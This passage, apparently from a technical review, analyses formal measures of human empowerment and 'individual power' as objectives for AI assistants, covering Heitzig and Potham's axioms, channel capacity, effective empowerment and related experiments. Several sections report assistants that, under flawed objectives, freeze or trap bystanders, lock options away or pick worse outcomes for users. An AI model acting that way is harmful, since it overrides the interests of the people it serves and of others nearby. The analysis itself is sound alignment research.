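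Some later methods have the same weakness. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues train assistants to maximise *effective empowerment*, the information that a person's actions carry about later states under the policy the person actually follows. They chose this measure so that assistants would help people reach the states they want, rather than all states. But an action can't carry more information than its entropy, so at the junction, the action of the person with $\beta = 5$ can carry at most 0.06 bits about where they will end up, however helpful the assistant is.

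The philosopher Patrick Suppes would have been less troubled by these results. In *Rationality, Habits and Freedom*, he argues that uncertainty is an essential characteristic of freedom, and that entropy is the natural measure of freedom in individual choices, markets and elections. In his earlier *The Nature and Measurement of Freedom*, he compares an election in which three candidates each receive about a third of the votes with an election between two candidates. The first has an entropy of about 1.58 bits, while the second can have at most 1 bit. Suppes thinks almost everyone would regard the first result as evidence of a freer election, other things being equal.

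The comparison works better for an electorate than for one person. Votes spread over several candidates suggest that people with different aims could all act on their aims. The entropy of one person's choices at a junction mostly reflects how undecided they are, and someone who walks straight to the doctor is no less free than someone who hesitates. Even in a two-candidate election, if 95% of voters choose the same candidate, the entropy is only 0.29 bits whether they voted out of conviction or fear.

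### Predictable text and bystanders

An assistant can also use predictability to decide when to take over from the person. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) does this with a language model that helps people write code. The method trains the assistant to add the longest continuation whose overall likelihood, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. The assistant therefore fills in routine code and stops where several continuations are plausible, so the person can concentrate on important design decisions.

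This assistant also brings people to points where their next action is hard to predict, but by completing the predictable part for them. A programmer with a firm aim achieves it sooner if it is ordinary, and can write the unusual part themselves if it isn't. The main risk is that the assistant treats a decision as routine because most people would make it the same way.

Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper increases one leader's choice, and its objective does not include anyone else. Yang and colleagues tested how assistants that also serve only one agent affect a bystander. They generated 400 random grids of 25 squares with walls and boxes, and placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in each. One type of assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with it. They did not test a choice-maximising helper. The table shows how often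 the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These figures show that the assistant's objective matters, but not how the bystander would have fared with no assistant, because an assistant acting at random might free a trapped bystander by luck or freeze it for no reason. In the last row, the goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its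 calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

Ignoring the user's goal caused a different problem for assistants that could push boxes but not pull them. In one grid, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. In another grid, where the assistant could move any box, the bystander began trapped in a corner. Both kinds of assistant left it there, but the goal-inferring one did more harm because it had no reason to consider a corner where the user's goals never appeared. An assistant that maximised the user's discrete choice would have some reason to clear the corner, because the user could then reach more squares.

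Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 grids in which the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

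## The effective number of goals a person can attain

A helper rewarded for making a person's next action hard to predict can gain by locking the doctor's office. Heitzig and Potham avoid this fault with a measure called *individual power*, which takes each possible goal in turn and estimates how well the person would do if they pursued it. Suppose the person at the junction might want to see either the doctor or the friend, and heads the right way with probability 0.88 in both cases. With each probability squared and delay ignored, their individual power is 0.63 bits. Taking more care, so that the probability rises to 0.993, increases their power to 0.98 bits, whereas it lowered immediate choice. Locking the doctor's office reduces their power from the original 0.63 bits to −0.37.

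### The achievability of a single goal

Let $C_g(s)$ be the achievability of goal $g$, a set of states, from state $s$. It is 1 within the goal and 0 in any final state outside it. In every other state,

$$C_g(s) = \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the person's discount factor. The average covers chance, the AI's policy, other people's behaviour and the way this person would act if they wanted $g$. The AI therefore needs a model of how people pursue goals.

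Suppose a person wants to see the doctor. They catch a bus and arrive in one step with probability 0.5, and otherwise they arrive in two. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the achievability is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 0.855. The calculation stops at the first state that belongs to the goal, so finding shelter and losing it the next day does not lower the achievability of "having shelter".

Heitzig and Potham support this definition with six axioms. Achievability must depend only on the probabilities of what happens. It must be 0 exactly when the person cannot reach the goal, and 1 only once they have reached it. It must depend on the achievabilities one step ahead, and rise smoothly with them. If two situations lead to the same next state with the same probability, the goal's achievability from that state must not affect which situation has the higher achievability.

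Other formulas also satisfy these axioms. For example, an AI could square the average at every step, so that $C_g(s) = \gamma\,(\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')])^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a coin toss followed by a sure step would then score 0.18, while a sure step followed by a coin toss would score 0.05, although both succeed half the time after two steps. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that choosing the simplest form that fits was a pragmatic decision.

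### What each axiom contributes

The formula $I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^\zeta$, with $\zeta > 1$, combines the goals. The sum inside the logarithm is the *effective number of goals*. A goal the person has already attained adds 1 to this sum, a goal out of reach adds 0, and an uncertain or distant goal adds an amount in between. Seven further axioms lead to this formula.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes to the formula |
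|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Power depends on how achievable the goals are, not on which goals they are | Every goal has the same weight |
| Continuity and increase | Making any goal more achievable raises power, without jumps | Each step of the formula is continuous and increasing |
| Independence | A goal that is equally achievable in two states does not affect which state ranks higher | Each goal makes a separate contribution, and one adds them up |
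| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal the person cannot achieve changes nothing | Such a goal contributes 0 |
| Reliability preference | Moving achievability from a less achievable goal to a more achievable one raises power | The contribution grows faster than the achievability |
| Delay invariance | Multiplying every achievability by the same factor never changes a ranking | The contribution is a power, $C^\zeta$, with $\zeta > 1$ |
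| Additivity | Power over two independent situations is the sum of the power over each | The logarithm |

Delay invariance rules out letting each goal contribute $C + C^2$ instead of a single power. With that sum, one certain goal would contribute 2, and three goals with an achievability of 0.45 each would contribute 1.96 in total, so the certain goal would rank higher. If a delay halved every achievability, the totals would be 0.75 and 0.83, and the ranking would switch. With $C^\zeta$, a common delay multiplies every contribution by the same number, so it can't change the order.

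Additivity means, for example, that a free choice among four meals and an unrelated free choice between two films give 2 + 1 = 3 bits, the logarithm of the eight combinations. The proof requires a joint goal's achievability to be the product of the separate achievabilities, which is only true without discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if a meal and a film are each certain after one step, each has an achievability of 0.9. Having both at that point also has an achievability of 0.9, but the product is 0.81. If $\zeta = 2$, the separate scores then add up to 0.3 bits less than the joint score. This matters little when comparing single states for one person, because the logarithm doesn't change their order.

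### Giving every goal the same weight

Neutrality, the axiom behind the odd result with the hallway and the paint, also affects small trade-offs. If an assistant lowers a person's chance of reaching the doctor from 1 to 0.9 but raises their chance of having a mauve wall from 0 to 0.5, the effective number of goals rises from 1 to 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. By this measure, the assistant has made the person more powerful, even if they urgently need the doctor.

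Under the independence axiom, a goal's contribution can't depend on what else the person can achieve, which makes this problem harder to fix. A second tin of nearly identical blue paint therefore adds as much as a tin of red, as it did under Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule.

The argument for neutral weights is that any others would express somebody's judgement about which goals matter. If an AI weighted goals by how common they are, it would do less to protect people with unusual aims. Heitzig and Potham also want the AI to rely mainly on the structure of its world model, meaning which actions lead to which states, because they expect it to infer that structure more robustly than it infers what things mean to people.

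They nevertheless describe a middle ground in which the AI gradually learns what a person wants and replaces the equal weights with its current probabilities for each goal. This gives up neutrality and still might not help someone who seldom needs a doctor but often thinks about decorating. The weights would also have to include how much each goal matters, as they do in Kreps's formula.

### Preferring reliable goals

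Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Anna can choose either of two of them, and Ben can choose between two fair coin tosses, one that decides between the first two outcomes and one that decides between the last two. Anna has 1 bit for any $\zeta$, while Ben has $2 - \zeta$ bits. He therefore equals Anna at $\zeta = 1$, but has 0 bits at $\zeta = 2$ and −1 bit at $\zeta = 3$.

Heitzig and Potham use a comparison of this kind to motivate the reliability axiom. Its appeal is that Anna can make plans that depend on the outcome and Ben can't. But if each is equally likely to want any of the four outcomes, each has a one-half chance of getting the one they want. Someone who wanted an outcome that Anna can't have would rather be in Ben's position.

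The axiom also applies when nobody gains a free choice. Suppose a person can get to the library with probability 0.9 and to a friend's house with probability 0.3, and an assistant can either make reaching the library certain or raise the chance of reaching the friend to 0.5. With $\zeta = 2$, improving the library route adds 0.19 to the effective number of goals. Improving the route to the friend adds only 0.16, although it raises the probability by twice as much. Economists usually favour transfers from the better off to the worse off, which is called the Pigou–Dalton principle. Heitzig and Potham adopt this principle for differences between people but reverse it for the goals of one person.

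As a result, ambitious goals count for very little. A goal with a 10% chance of success adds 0.01, so 100 of them match one certain goal. The exponent also penalises slow goals as if they were risky. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain goal 69 steps away has an achievability of about 0.5, so it adds about 0.25, the same as an immediate goal with a 50% chance of success. A robot that measured steps in minutes might give almost no weight to finishing a degree unless its discount factor were extremely close to 1.

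The axioms also don't imply that $\zeta$ must exceed 1. The axioms for a single goal leave the scale of achievability open, so they would allow the square root of the discounted probability as the measure. With that measure, the reliability axiom only requires the exponent on the probability itself to exceed 1/2. An exponent of 0.8 would then satisfy every axiom but favour spreading a given amount of probability over more goals. The preference for reliable outcomes therefore depends on choosing probability as the scale, as well as on the reliability axiom.

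Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe $\zeta$ as a choice between breadth and peak capability. A larger value gives more weight to the goals that a person can achieve best, and less to having many moderately achievable goals. They also allow $\zeta = 1$, which the reliability axiom rules out.

### The case for $\zeta = 2$

The axioms leave open how far above 1 the exponent should be. Heitzig and Potham argue for 2 by considering a single decision with $k$ possible outcomes, each of which is a goal:

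- If the person can bring about any outcome they like, their power is $\log_2 k$.
- If the same outcome always follows, whatever they do, their power is 0.
- If chance picks the outcome and every one is equally likely, whatever they do, their power is $(1 - \zeta)\log_2 k$.

They interpret the first case as one in which the person has all the power and nature none, and the last as the reverse. It seems natural for the two scores to be equally far from zero, which requires $\zeta = 2$. With four outcomes, the scores are then 2, 0 and −2 bits.

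This is an argument for a tidy scale, and it has an odd consequence. A prisoner who gets the same meal every day has 0 bits of power over meals, while a prisoner whose meal is picked from four by a fair draw has −2 bits. Yet neither can influence which meal they get, and if each is equally likely to want any of the four, each has a one-quarter chance of getting the meal they want.

The argument also conflicts with the coverage condition, which requires every state, including the present one, to belong to some goal. This always adds at least 1 to the effective number of goals, so power can't be negative. If the present state is a separate goal and delay doesn't matter, the scores for the three cases become about 2.3, 1 and 0.3 bits, which are no longer symmetric.

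Heitzig and Potham add that $\zeta = 2$ simplifies a formula connecting their measure with channel capacity, and relates the measure to collision entropy, a standard measure of randomness. If delay doesn't matter, $C^2$ is the probability of succeeding in two independent attempts, so dividing the effective number of goals by the length of the list gives the probability that a person with a randomly drawn goal would succeed twice in a row. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly interpret $C^\zeta$, for any $\zeta$, as the likelihood of an abstract "success" event. These interpretations make the number easier to understand, but don't explain why two successes are a better test than one or three.

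### Human error and the best size of menu

The measure depends on how well people actually pursue their goals, so extra options can reduce a person's power. Heitzig and Potham show this with a robot that decides how many items to put on a menu. Each item fulfils a different goal, and the person is Boltzmann-rational, valuing the item they want at 1 and all others at 0. With $k$ items, they pick the right one with probability

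$$C = \frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + k - 1}.$$

Their power is therefore $\log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 C$. Another item adds a goal, which increases the first term, but also gives the person another way to go wrong, which reduces the second. Treating $k$ as continuous and setting the derivative to zero gives the best size:

$$k^* = \frac{e^\beta - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is about 19 items.

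| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power (bits) | Power without errors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 2.14 | 3.00 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 2.08 | 5.64 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.51 | 6.64 |

On the best menu in this example, where $\beta = 3$, the person picks the wrong item almost half the time, although Heitzig and Potham conclude that their robot will avoid overwhelming people with options. Unless $\beta$ is small, the chance of success at the best menu size is about $1 - 1/\zeta$, because the robot offers more careful people longer menus. To keep errors near one in ten, $\zeta$ would have to be about 10, and a goal with a 50% chance of success would then count for only a thousandth as much as a certain one.

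Removing items from a menu can raise a person's measured power while making them less likely to get what they want. If a person is equally likely to want any of 100 items and the robot removes 81 of them at random, their power rises from 1.5 to 2.4 bits. But their chance of getting what they want falls from 17% to 10%, because the robot has probably removed it. Power favors a limited menu here because the measure combines human error with a preference for reliability. Without that preference ($\zeta = 1$), every additional item raises the person's power, though by less and less, even when they make errors.

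The limit also depends on the kind of error. In some of their other examples, Heitzig and Potham assume that a person makes mistakes at a fixed rate. If someone picks the right item 95% of the time, errors subtract 0.15 bits however long the menu is, so the robot should add items indefinitely. Real menus probably lie somewhere between these models. A thousand books in a heap are much harder to choose from than a thousand on labelled shelves, but the Boltzmann formula treats the two cases the same unless $\beta$ differs between them.

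Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version suggests values of $\beta$ between about 3 and 7, based on people making errors between 5% and 0.1% of the time when choosing between two things. With $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has from 19 to about 1,100 items. The robot's advice therefore depends heavily on small differences in the error rate, which would be hard to measure in daily life.

Errors can reverse the ranking of the hallway and the paint. With $\zeta = 2$, the two destinations give more power than the eight shades if $\beta$ is below about 1.6, that is, if the person would choose wrongly between two options more than one time in six. The robot would then clear the hallway because eight tins are confusing, and it would still take no account of how important the doctor is.

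More usefully, $\beta$ can vary from state to state. Heitzig and Potham point out that this gives the robot a reason to prefer states in which people make fewer mistakes. For example, it might postpone a complicated question until the person has slept.

### How the measure changed between 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham called the measure *ICCEA power*, for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power. The formula and the resulting menu size were the same. They derived the separate contributions of the goals from axioms, but chose the power law and $\zeta > 1$ for the behaviour they would encourage in the robot, and called the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". The 2026 version derives all three from the axioms in the table, subject to the gaps described above.

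The definition of a goal became less restrictive in 2026. The 2025 definition required that a person who reached one state in a goal could not later reach another state in the same goal, because the formula would otherwise have counted one success several times. A goal consisting only of final states, for example, met this condition. The 2026 recursion stops at the first success, so it does not need the condition.

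The model of the person also changed. The 2025 version assumed that people act as though the robot will do the worst thing its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham did not consider this realistic, but assumed it to give the robot a reason to make commitments. The 2026 version accepts any model of how people pursue goals, and moves their own example to an appendix, where it no longer uses the worst-case assumption. It also assumes that no state ever recurs. Without that assumption, the 2025 equations for human behaviour can have several solutions for the same $\beta$, because a person who expects to make mistakes later has less reason to be careful now.

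Only the 2025 version includes an experiment. A robot and a simulated person shared a small gridworld, where a locked door that the person could not open kept them out of part of the grid. Every open square was a possible goal, and $\zeta$ was 2. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about which square the person wanted to reach. A penalty on changes in the robot's own abilities might have encouraged the opposite behavior. However, opening the door made many squares reachable without making any other goal much harder to achieve, so the experiment did not test the trade-offs in which neutrality and the preference for reliability are most doubtful.

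Neither version tests the measure on people, so there is no evidence that someone with 2 bits of power is better able to lead the life they want than someone with 1. The 2026 version announces a companion paper on estimating the measure in large worlds and testing it empirically. Heitzig and Potham say trials with human subjects are badly needed, and that independent researchers should try to find faults in the whole approach.

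Heitzig co-wrote the later work with Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, so it is not independent in this sense. It keeps the formula for individual power but drops the coverage condition, and assumes that the person has not yet attained any goal on the list. Someone who cannot achieve any of these goals then has an effective number of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. A robot that averaged this logarithm over uncertain futures would treat even a one-in-a-billion risk of such a state as worse than any finite loss.

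## Channel-capacity empowerment compared with goal achievement

Computing a person's individual power requires a list of goals and a model of how people pursue them. An assistant could compute a person's empowerment from a model of the world alone, using the measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. If empowerment reliably rose and fell with a person's ability to achieve goals, the assistant could use it to track that ability without anyone having to choose the goals.

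### Actions as messages

In information theory, a *channel* is anything, such as a telephone line, that takes an input and produces an output, perhaps with errors. Empowerment treats the world as a channel whose input is the person's next few actions and whose output is the state that follows.

The *mutual information* between a person's actions and the final state measures, in bits, how much seeing only that state reduces an observer's uncertainty about the actions, on average. If a person is equally likely to set a light switch to on or off, and the switch works, the mutual information is 1 bit, because the observer can tell from the light which one the person chose. It drops to 0 bits if the switch is disconnected, even if the light flickers unpredictably.

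Mutual information also depends on how often the person takes each action. Someone who nearly always leaves the light on tells the observer very little. The *channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any set of frequencies could produce, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to states. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give a formula equivalent to

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} \big[\, H(S_n \mid s) - H(S_n \mid a_1,\dots,a_n,\, s) \,\big],$$

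where $n$ is the number of actions. The first term is the entropy of the final state $S_n$, and the second is the entropy that remains once we know the actions. Subtracting the second term removes unpredictability that the person does not control. The frequencies $p$ serve only for the calculation, so the person need not behave that way.

The formula assumes that the person commits to all $n$ actions in advance. Suppose a caretaker leaves one of two exits unlocked at random each evening and locks it again later, so that the final state doesn't show which one it was. A person who must pick one exit without knowing which is unlocked gets out on half their attempts, and their empowerment is 0.32 bits. A person who can try the second exit after finding the first locked can choose whether to leave or stay, so their empowerment is 1 bit. Du and colleagues mention a later version of empowerment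 that allows for such reactions. Goal measures allow for them automatically, because a policy specifies what the person does in each state.

### Worlds without noise

If each sequence of actions determines the final state, the second term is zero. Capacity is then the largest entropy the final state can have, which is $\log_2 k$ bits for $k$ distinct outcomes. Individual power is also $\log_2 k$ if each outcome is a goal and the person makes no mistakes. The hallway therefore scores 1 bit and the paint 3 bits on both measures, so dropping the list of goals does not solve the paint problem.

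Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that if the frequencies are those of the leader's own behaviour, the expression in brackets is entropic choice minus the noise term. In a deterministic world the noise term is zero, so empowerment differs from entropic choice only in taking the maximum. Because of the maximum, someone who nearly always heads for the doctor still has 1 bit of empowerment at the junction, so a firm aim is not counted as a lack of freedom.

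Channel-capacity empowerment can miss real losses. If an assistant locks the doctor's office, the person can still walk either to the locked door or to the friend. An observer can tell these two states apart, so empowerment stays at 1 bit even though individual power falls.

### Two unreliable taxis

The measures can also disagree when every outcome matters to the person. Suppose someone orders a taxi to the doctor or to a friend. Taxi A turns up half the time and takes them where they asked; otherwise they stay at home. Taxi B always turns up but takes them to the other destination 12% of the time.

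Empowerment is 0.50 bits with taxi A and 0.47 bits with taxi B. The average achievability of the two destinations is 0.50 with A and 0.88 with B. Nearly everyone with an appointment would choose B, but an assistant that maximised empowerment would choose A.

With taxi A, an observer who finds the person at the doctor's knows they asked to go there, but an observer who finds them at home learns nothing about what they asked for. Taxi A therefore conveys half of the 1 bit in the request. With taxi B, wherever the observer finds the person, there is a 12% chance that they asked for the other place. This uncertainty has an entropy of 0.53 bits, which leaves a capacity of 0.47 bits. The two taxis would have equal capacity if B's driver were right 89% of the time.

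Capacity describes how much information a channel can carry over many uses. Someone who took 1,000 rides could send a message of nearly 500 bits with taxi A or about 470 bits with taxi B, by adding enough repetition for the observer to correct the errors. But a person who needs a doctor today needs this one ride to go to the right place, and capacity does not measure how likely that is.

If the driver went to the wrong place 88% of the time, the capacity would again be 0.47 bits, because the observer could infer that the passenger had asked for the other place. A passenger who knew this could ask for the place they didn't want, but one who didn't know would reach the doctor only 12% of the time.

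### A guarantee about goals

The taxis rule out a complete match, but empowerment might still be an approximate measure of goals. Heitzig and Potham prove a relationship for a single decision. They assume that each possible outcome is a goal, that there are no other goals, that the person is fully rational, and that $\zeta = 1$, so there is no preference for reliable goals. Individual power is then at least as large as empowerment:

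$$\log_2 \sum_s \max_a P(s \mid a) \;\geq\; \mathfrak{E}.$$

The proof uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution is from another. Let $Z$ be the sum on the left. Dividing each term by $Z$ gives a probability distribution $q$ over the outcomes. No action makes any outcome more than $Z$ times as likely as it is under $q$, so the divergence of each action's outcome distribution from $q$ is at most $\log_2 Z$. The mutual information is the average divergence of these distributions from the overall outcome distribution. Replacing the overall distribution with $q$ cannot lower this average, so the mutual information is also at most $\log_2 Z$, however often each action is chosen.

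Someone equally likely to want any of $k$ outcomes would get the one they want with probability $1/k$ if their action had no effect, and with probability $Z/k$ if they had some control over the outcome. So $Z$ is the factor by which control improves their chances. It is 1 when the action has no effect, and at least $2^{\mathfrak{E}}$ when empowerment is $\mathfrak{E}$ bits.

This guarantee does not determine which of two situations is better. If the evening at home counts as a third possible goal, $Z$ is 1.50 for taxi A and 1.76 for taxi B, while the guaranteed factors are 1.41 and 1.39. An assistant that replaced B with A would slightly raise the guaranteed factor while lowering $Z$.

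Heitzig and Potham also cover larger values of $\zeta$. Individual power is then at least

$$\max_p \big[\, I(a; s) - (\zeta - 1)\, H(s \mid a) \,\big],$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H(s \mid a)$ is the noise that remains when we know the action. Ordinary empowerment subtracts the noise once, and this version subtracts it $\zeta$ times. With $\zeta = 2$, taxi A scores −0.50 bits and taxi B −0.06, which puts B ahead. In this example any $\zeta$ above about 1.06 is enough to change the order.

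The inequality fails if the person makes mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 2$ picks the right one of eight tins with probability 0.51. The achievabilities add up to about 4.1, so individual power at $\zeta = 1$ is 2.0 bits, below the 3 bits of empowerment. Heitzig and Potham conclude that channel capacity in effect describes a fully rational person. They conjecture that similar inequalities hold for sequences of decisions.

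### Effective empowerment and reward

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues relate empowerment to the reward that people actually obtain. They use *effective empowerment*, which drops the maximum and takes the person's behaviour as it is:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $a_t$ is the person's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later, on average about $1/(1-\gamma)$. The sum gives the assistant a reason to help the person reach situations where their later actions will also matter. Dropping the maximum makes the measure much easier to estimate, because the assistant can learn from the behaviour it observes.

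It also changes what the measure describes. Myers and colleagues picture the distribution of future states after each action as a point, and describe mutual information as the distance from the average point to the furthest ones. That description is true of channel capacity, but not of the mutual information under most behaviour. The careful person at the junction, with $\beta = 5$, goes to the friend so rarely that this action's outcome lies 7.2 bits from the average point. Their effective empowerment for that decision is only 0.06 bits, because each distance is weighted by how often they take the action.

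The main theorem says that, for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J,$$

where $J$ is the average reward of a Boltzmann-rational person over many possible reward functions, and $e$ is about 2.718. High effective empowerment would therefore guarantee some reward. Myers and colleagues describe this as the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward, as far as they know.

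The theorem assumes that the reward functions are uniformly distributed, meaning that each divides a fixed total among the states, up to a constant, and every division is equally likely. On average, no state is then more desirable than another, much as in the measures with one goal for every state. Myers and colleagues say that other distributions would need a correction for states that people are more likely to want. The theorem also assumes that the person and the assistant can behave in a way that gives every state a positive chance of occurring from the starting state.

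The proof also assumes a horizon so long that the present action no longer affects where the person ends up. The action still carries information about the distant future, but only because it reveals the person's goal, which shapes everything they do later. In the limit the theorem covers, effective empowerment therefore no longer measures the influence of single actions.

The reachability assumption allows permanent choices, and these affect the distant future. Suppose a person can commit for good to either of two careers or put off the decision. Every state is reachable from the start. If $\beta$ is 0.1, they choose almost at random, and their eventual career carries about 1 bit of information about their actions. That is about 0.69 nats, the natural-logarithm units the proof uses, so the left side of the inequality is about 0.83. Since $J$ cannot exceed 1, the right side is at most 0.04.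 The theorem is therefore false as stated, although it might hold in worlds where the effects of each action eventually fade.

Another step in the proof is faulty. It bounds the information an action carries about the person's goal by $(\beta \bar{R}/e)^2$, where $\bar{R}$ is the person's average reward. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, with each equally likely to be the good one. The action then carries 0.111 nats, which exceeds the bound of 0.072. The example refutes the argument for this step but not the theorem, because its rewards are not uniform in the theorem's sense.

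The lemma behind that step does support a limit based on the difference in value between the best and worst actions. In the example, this limit is 0.135, which is correct. A theorem built on it would instead show that an action carries much information about the person's goal only when that difference is large. It would not show how much reward the person gets.

Even a correct lower bound of this kind would not show which of two situations is better. With $\beta = 5$, the theorem's inequality would guarantee a reward of at least 0.11 if effective empowerment were 0.04, and at least 0.16 if it were 0.09. But the actual rewards could be 0.8 in the first situation and 0.2 in the second. The bound also weakens as $\beta$ grows, so it is weakest for people who choose most carefully.

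### Preparing for an unknown task

Researchers also use mutual information to train agents that don't yet know their task. In *skill learning*, an agent learns a set of policies, called skills, without any reward. Many methods maximise the mutual information between the skill in use and the states the agent visits, so that an observer could tell the skills apart from those states. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, study how well this prepares the agent for a reward function that an adversary chooses later.

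Let $\rho$ be the share of time the agent spends in each state before it knows its task, with later time discounted. Once the adversary reveals the reward function $r$, the agent changes this to $\rho^*$. It pays for any reward it still misses, known as *regret*, and for the divergence of $\rho^*$ from $\rho$, which represents the cost of adapting. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that

$$\max_{p(z)} I(s; z) \;=\; \min_{\rho}\, \max_{r}\, \min_{\rho^*} \big[\, \text{regret}(\rho^*, r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho) \,\big],$$

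where $z$ is the skill. The best preparation is the average behaviour of the skills that maximise mutual information. The theorem relies on an idealised form of adaptation, in which the agent makes the change exactly and doesn't have to gather data first.

This does connect information with goals, but it gives no reason to want more empowerment. If an agent can stay with whichever of the eight tins it picks, the best preparation is to spend an eighth of the time on each. The adversary then makes one tin so valuable that the agent has to switch to it completely. The penalty is the divergence from an even spread, which is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. With two tins it would be 1 bit, so in this example more empowerment means a larger penalty for not knowing what one will want. The theorem identifies the best preparation within one world, while an assistant that raises a person's empowerment changes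 the world.

Eysenbach and colleagues also show that the learned skills do not, in general, include an optimal policy for every reward function, however many skills the agent learns. Every skill is optimal for some reward function, but beyond a certain number the agent only learns duplicates. The method gives no weight to a policy whose states are closer to the average than those of other policies, even if it is the best policy for some task.

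Channel capacity leaves out useful actions for the same reason. Suppose a person at home can call the doctor or a friend. The one they call comes over with probability 0.8, and otherwise they have a quiet evening. They can also hang up a "do not disturb" sign, which gives them a quiet evening with probability 0.6, while the doctor and the friend each come over with probability 0.2. Their empowerment is 0.8 bits, and the sign has frequency zero in the mix of actions that achieves it.

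An assistant could throw the sign away without lowering empowerment. But the chance of a quiet evening for someone who wants one would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and the average achievability of the three goals from 0.73 to 0.60.

### How the actions are encoded

Another objection to empowerment, that it depends on how a designer writes down the person's actions, is only partly right. Listing an action twice doesn't change empowerment, because the copy has the same effects as the original and so doesn't change the maximum.

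Measures that model human error are more vulnerable on this point. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 2$ goes to the doctor with probability 0.88 when the alternative is the friend. If the model lists three equivalent ways of walking to the friend, the probability falls to 0.71, because the person has some chance of choosing each listed action by mistake. Getting to the doctor then counts as less achievable, although the person's actual situation is the same.

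The objection does apply to the horizon, because $n$ counts actions. On an open grid, a person can reach 13 squares in two steps, so their empowerment is 3.7 bits. If the model records each step as two actions, lifting a foot and putting it down, a horizon of two covers only one step. The person can then reach five squares, and their empowerment is 2.3 bits. The encoding can also reverse a ranking, because a horizon too short to reach the paint tins leaves them out, while a longer one counts all eight.

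Discount factors have a milder form of the same problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal has an achievability of 0.9 if the model counts reaching it as one action and 0.81 if it counts it as two. Measuring the horizon and the discount in seconds would make both kinds of measure independent of how the model divides up actions, though the designer would still have to decide how far ahead to look.

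### Estimating empowerment

In small worlds, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes channel capacity from the probabilities of each outcome. It becomes impractical with many states or long horizons. Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn while working with a person, so they needed a faster method.

Their assistant maximises any ordinary reward it has, such as a penalty for collisions, plus a multiple of the person's estimated empowerment. In a gridworld, they could estimate empowerment directly by simulating 1,000 random futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. In one test, four blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of the grid, and the assistant could move the blocks.

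| Assistant | Person reaches goal | Steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every open space | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximises a faster substitute for empowerment | 100% | 6.7 |

The goal-inferring assistants failed when they put a block on the real goal, because the person then waited beside it and gave no further clue. Maximising empowerment avoided this but made the person's route longer. It was therefore safer than inferring the goal from a bad list, though slower than inferring it when the list was good.

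The faster substitute is the *variance* of the final states after random actions, which measures how widely those states spread. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the noise is about equal everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions. Otherwise, the assistant could reward spread that comes from sliding on ice.

Variance also measures how far apart the outcomes are instead of how many there are. Suppose the doctor and the friend are 100 metres apart, while the eight tins stand 10 centimetres apart on a shelf. If a person is equally likely to end up at each place, the variance of their position is 2,500 square metres for the hallway and about 0.05 for the paint. Unlike empowerment, variance ranks the hallway higher, but it would do the same if the two distant places were identical broom cupboards.

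Du and colleagues also tested the substitute with people playing a difficult spacecraft-landing game. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and players landed successfully more often. A steady craft is easier to land anywhere, so the assistant did not need to know which site the player was aiming for. An assistant that knew the player's goal still set the upper limit on performance.

### Learning effective empowerment from observation

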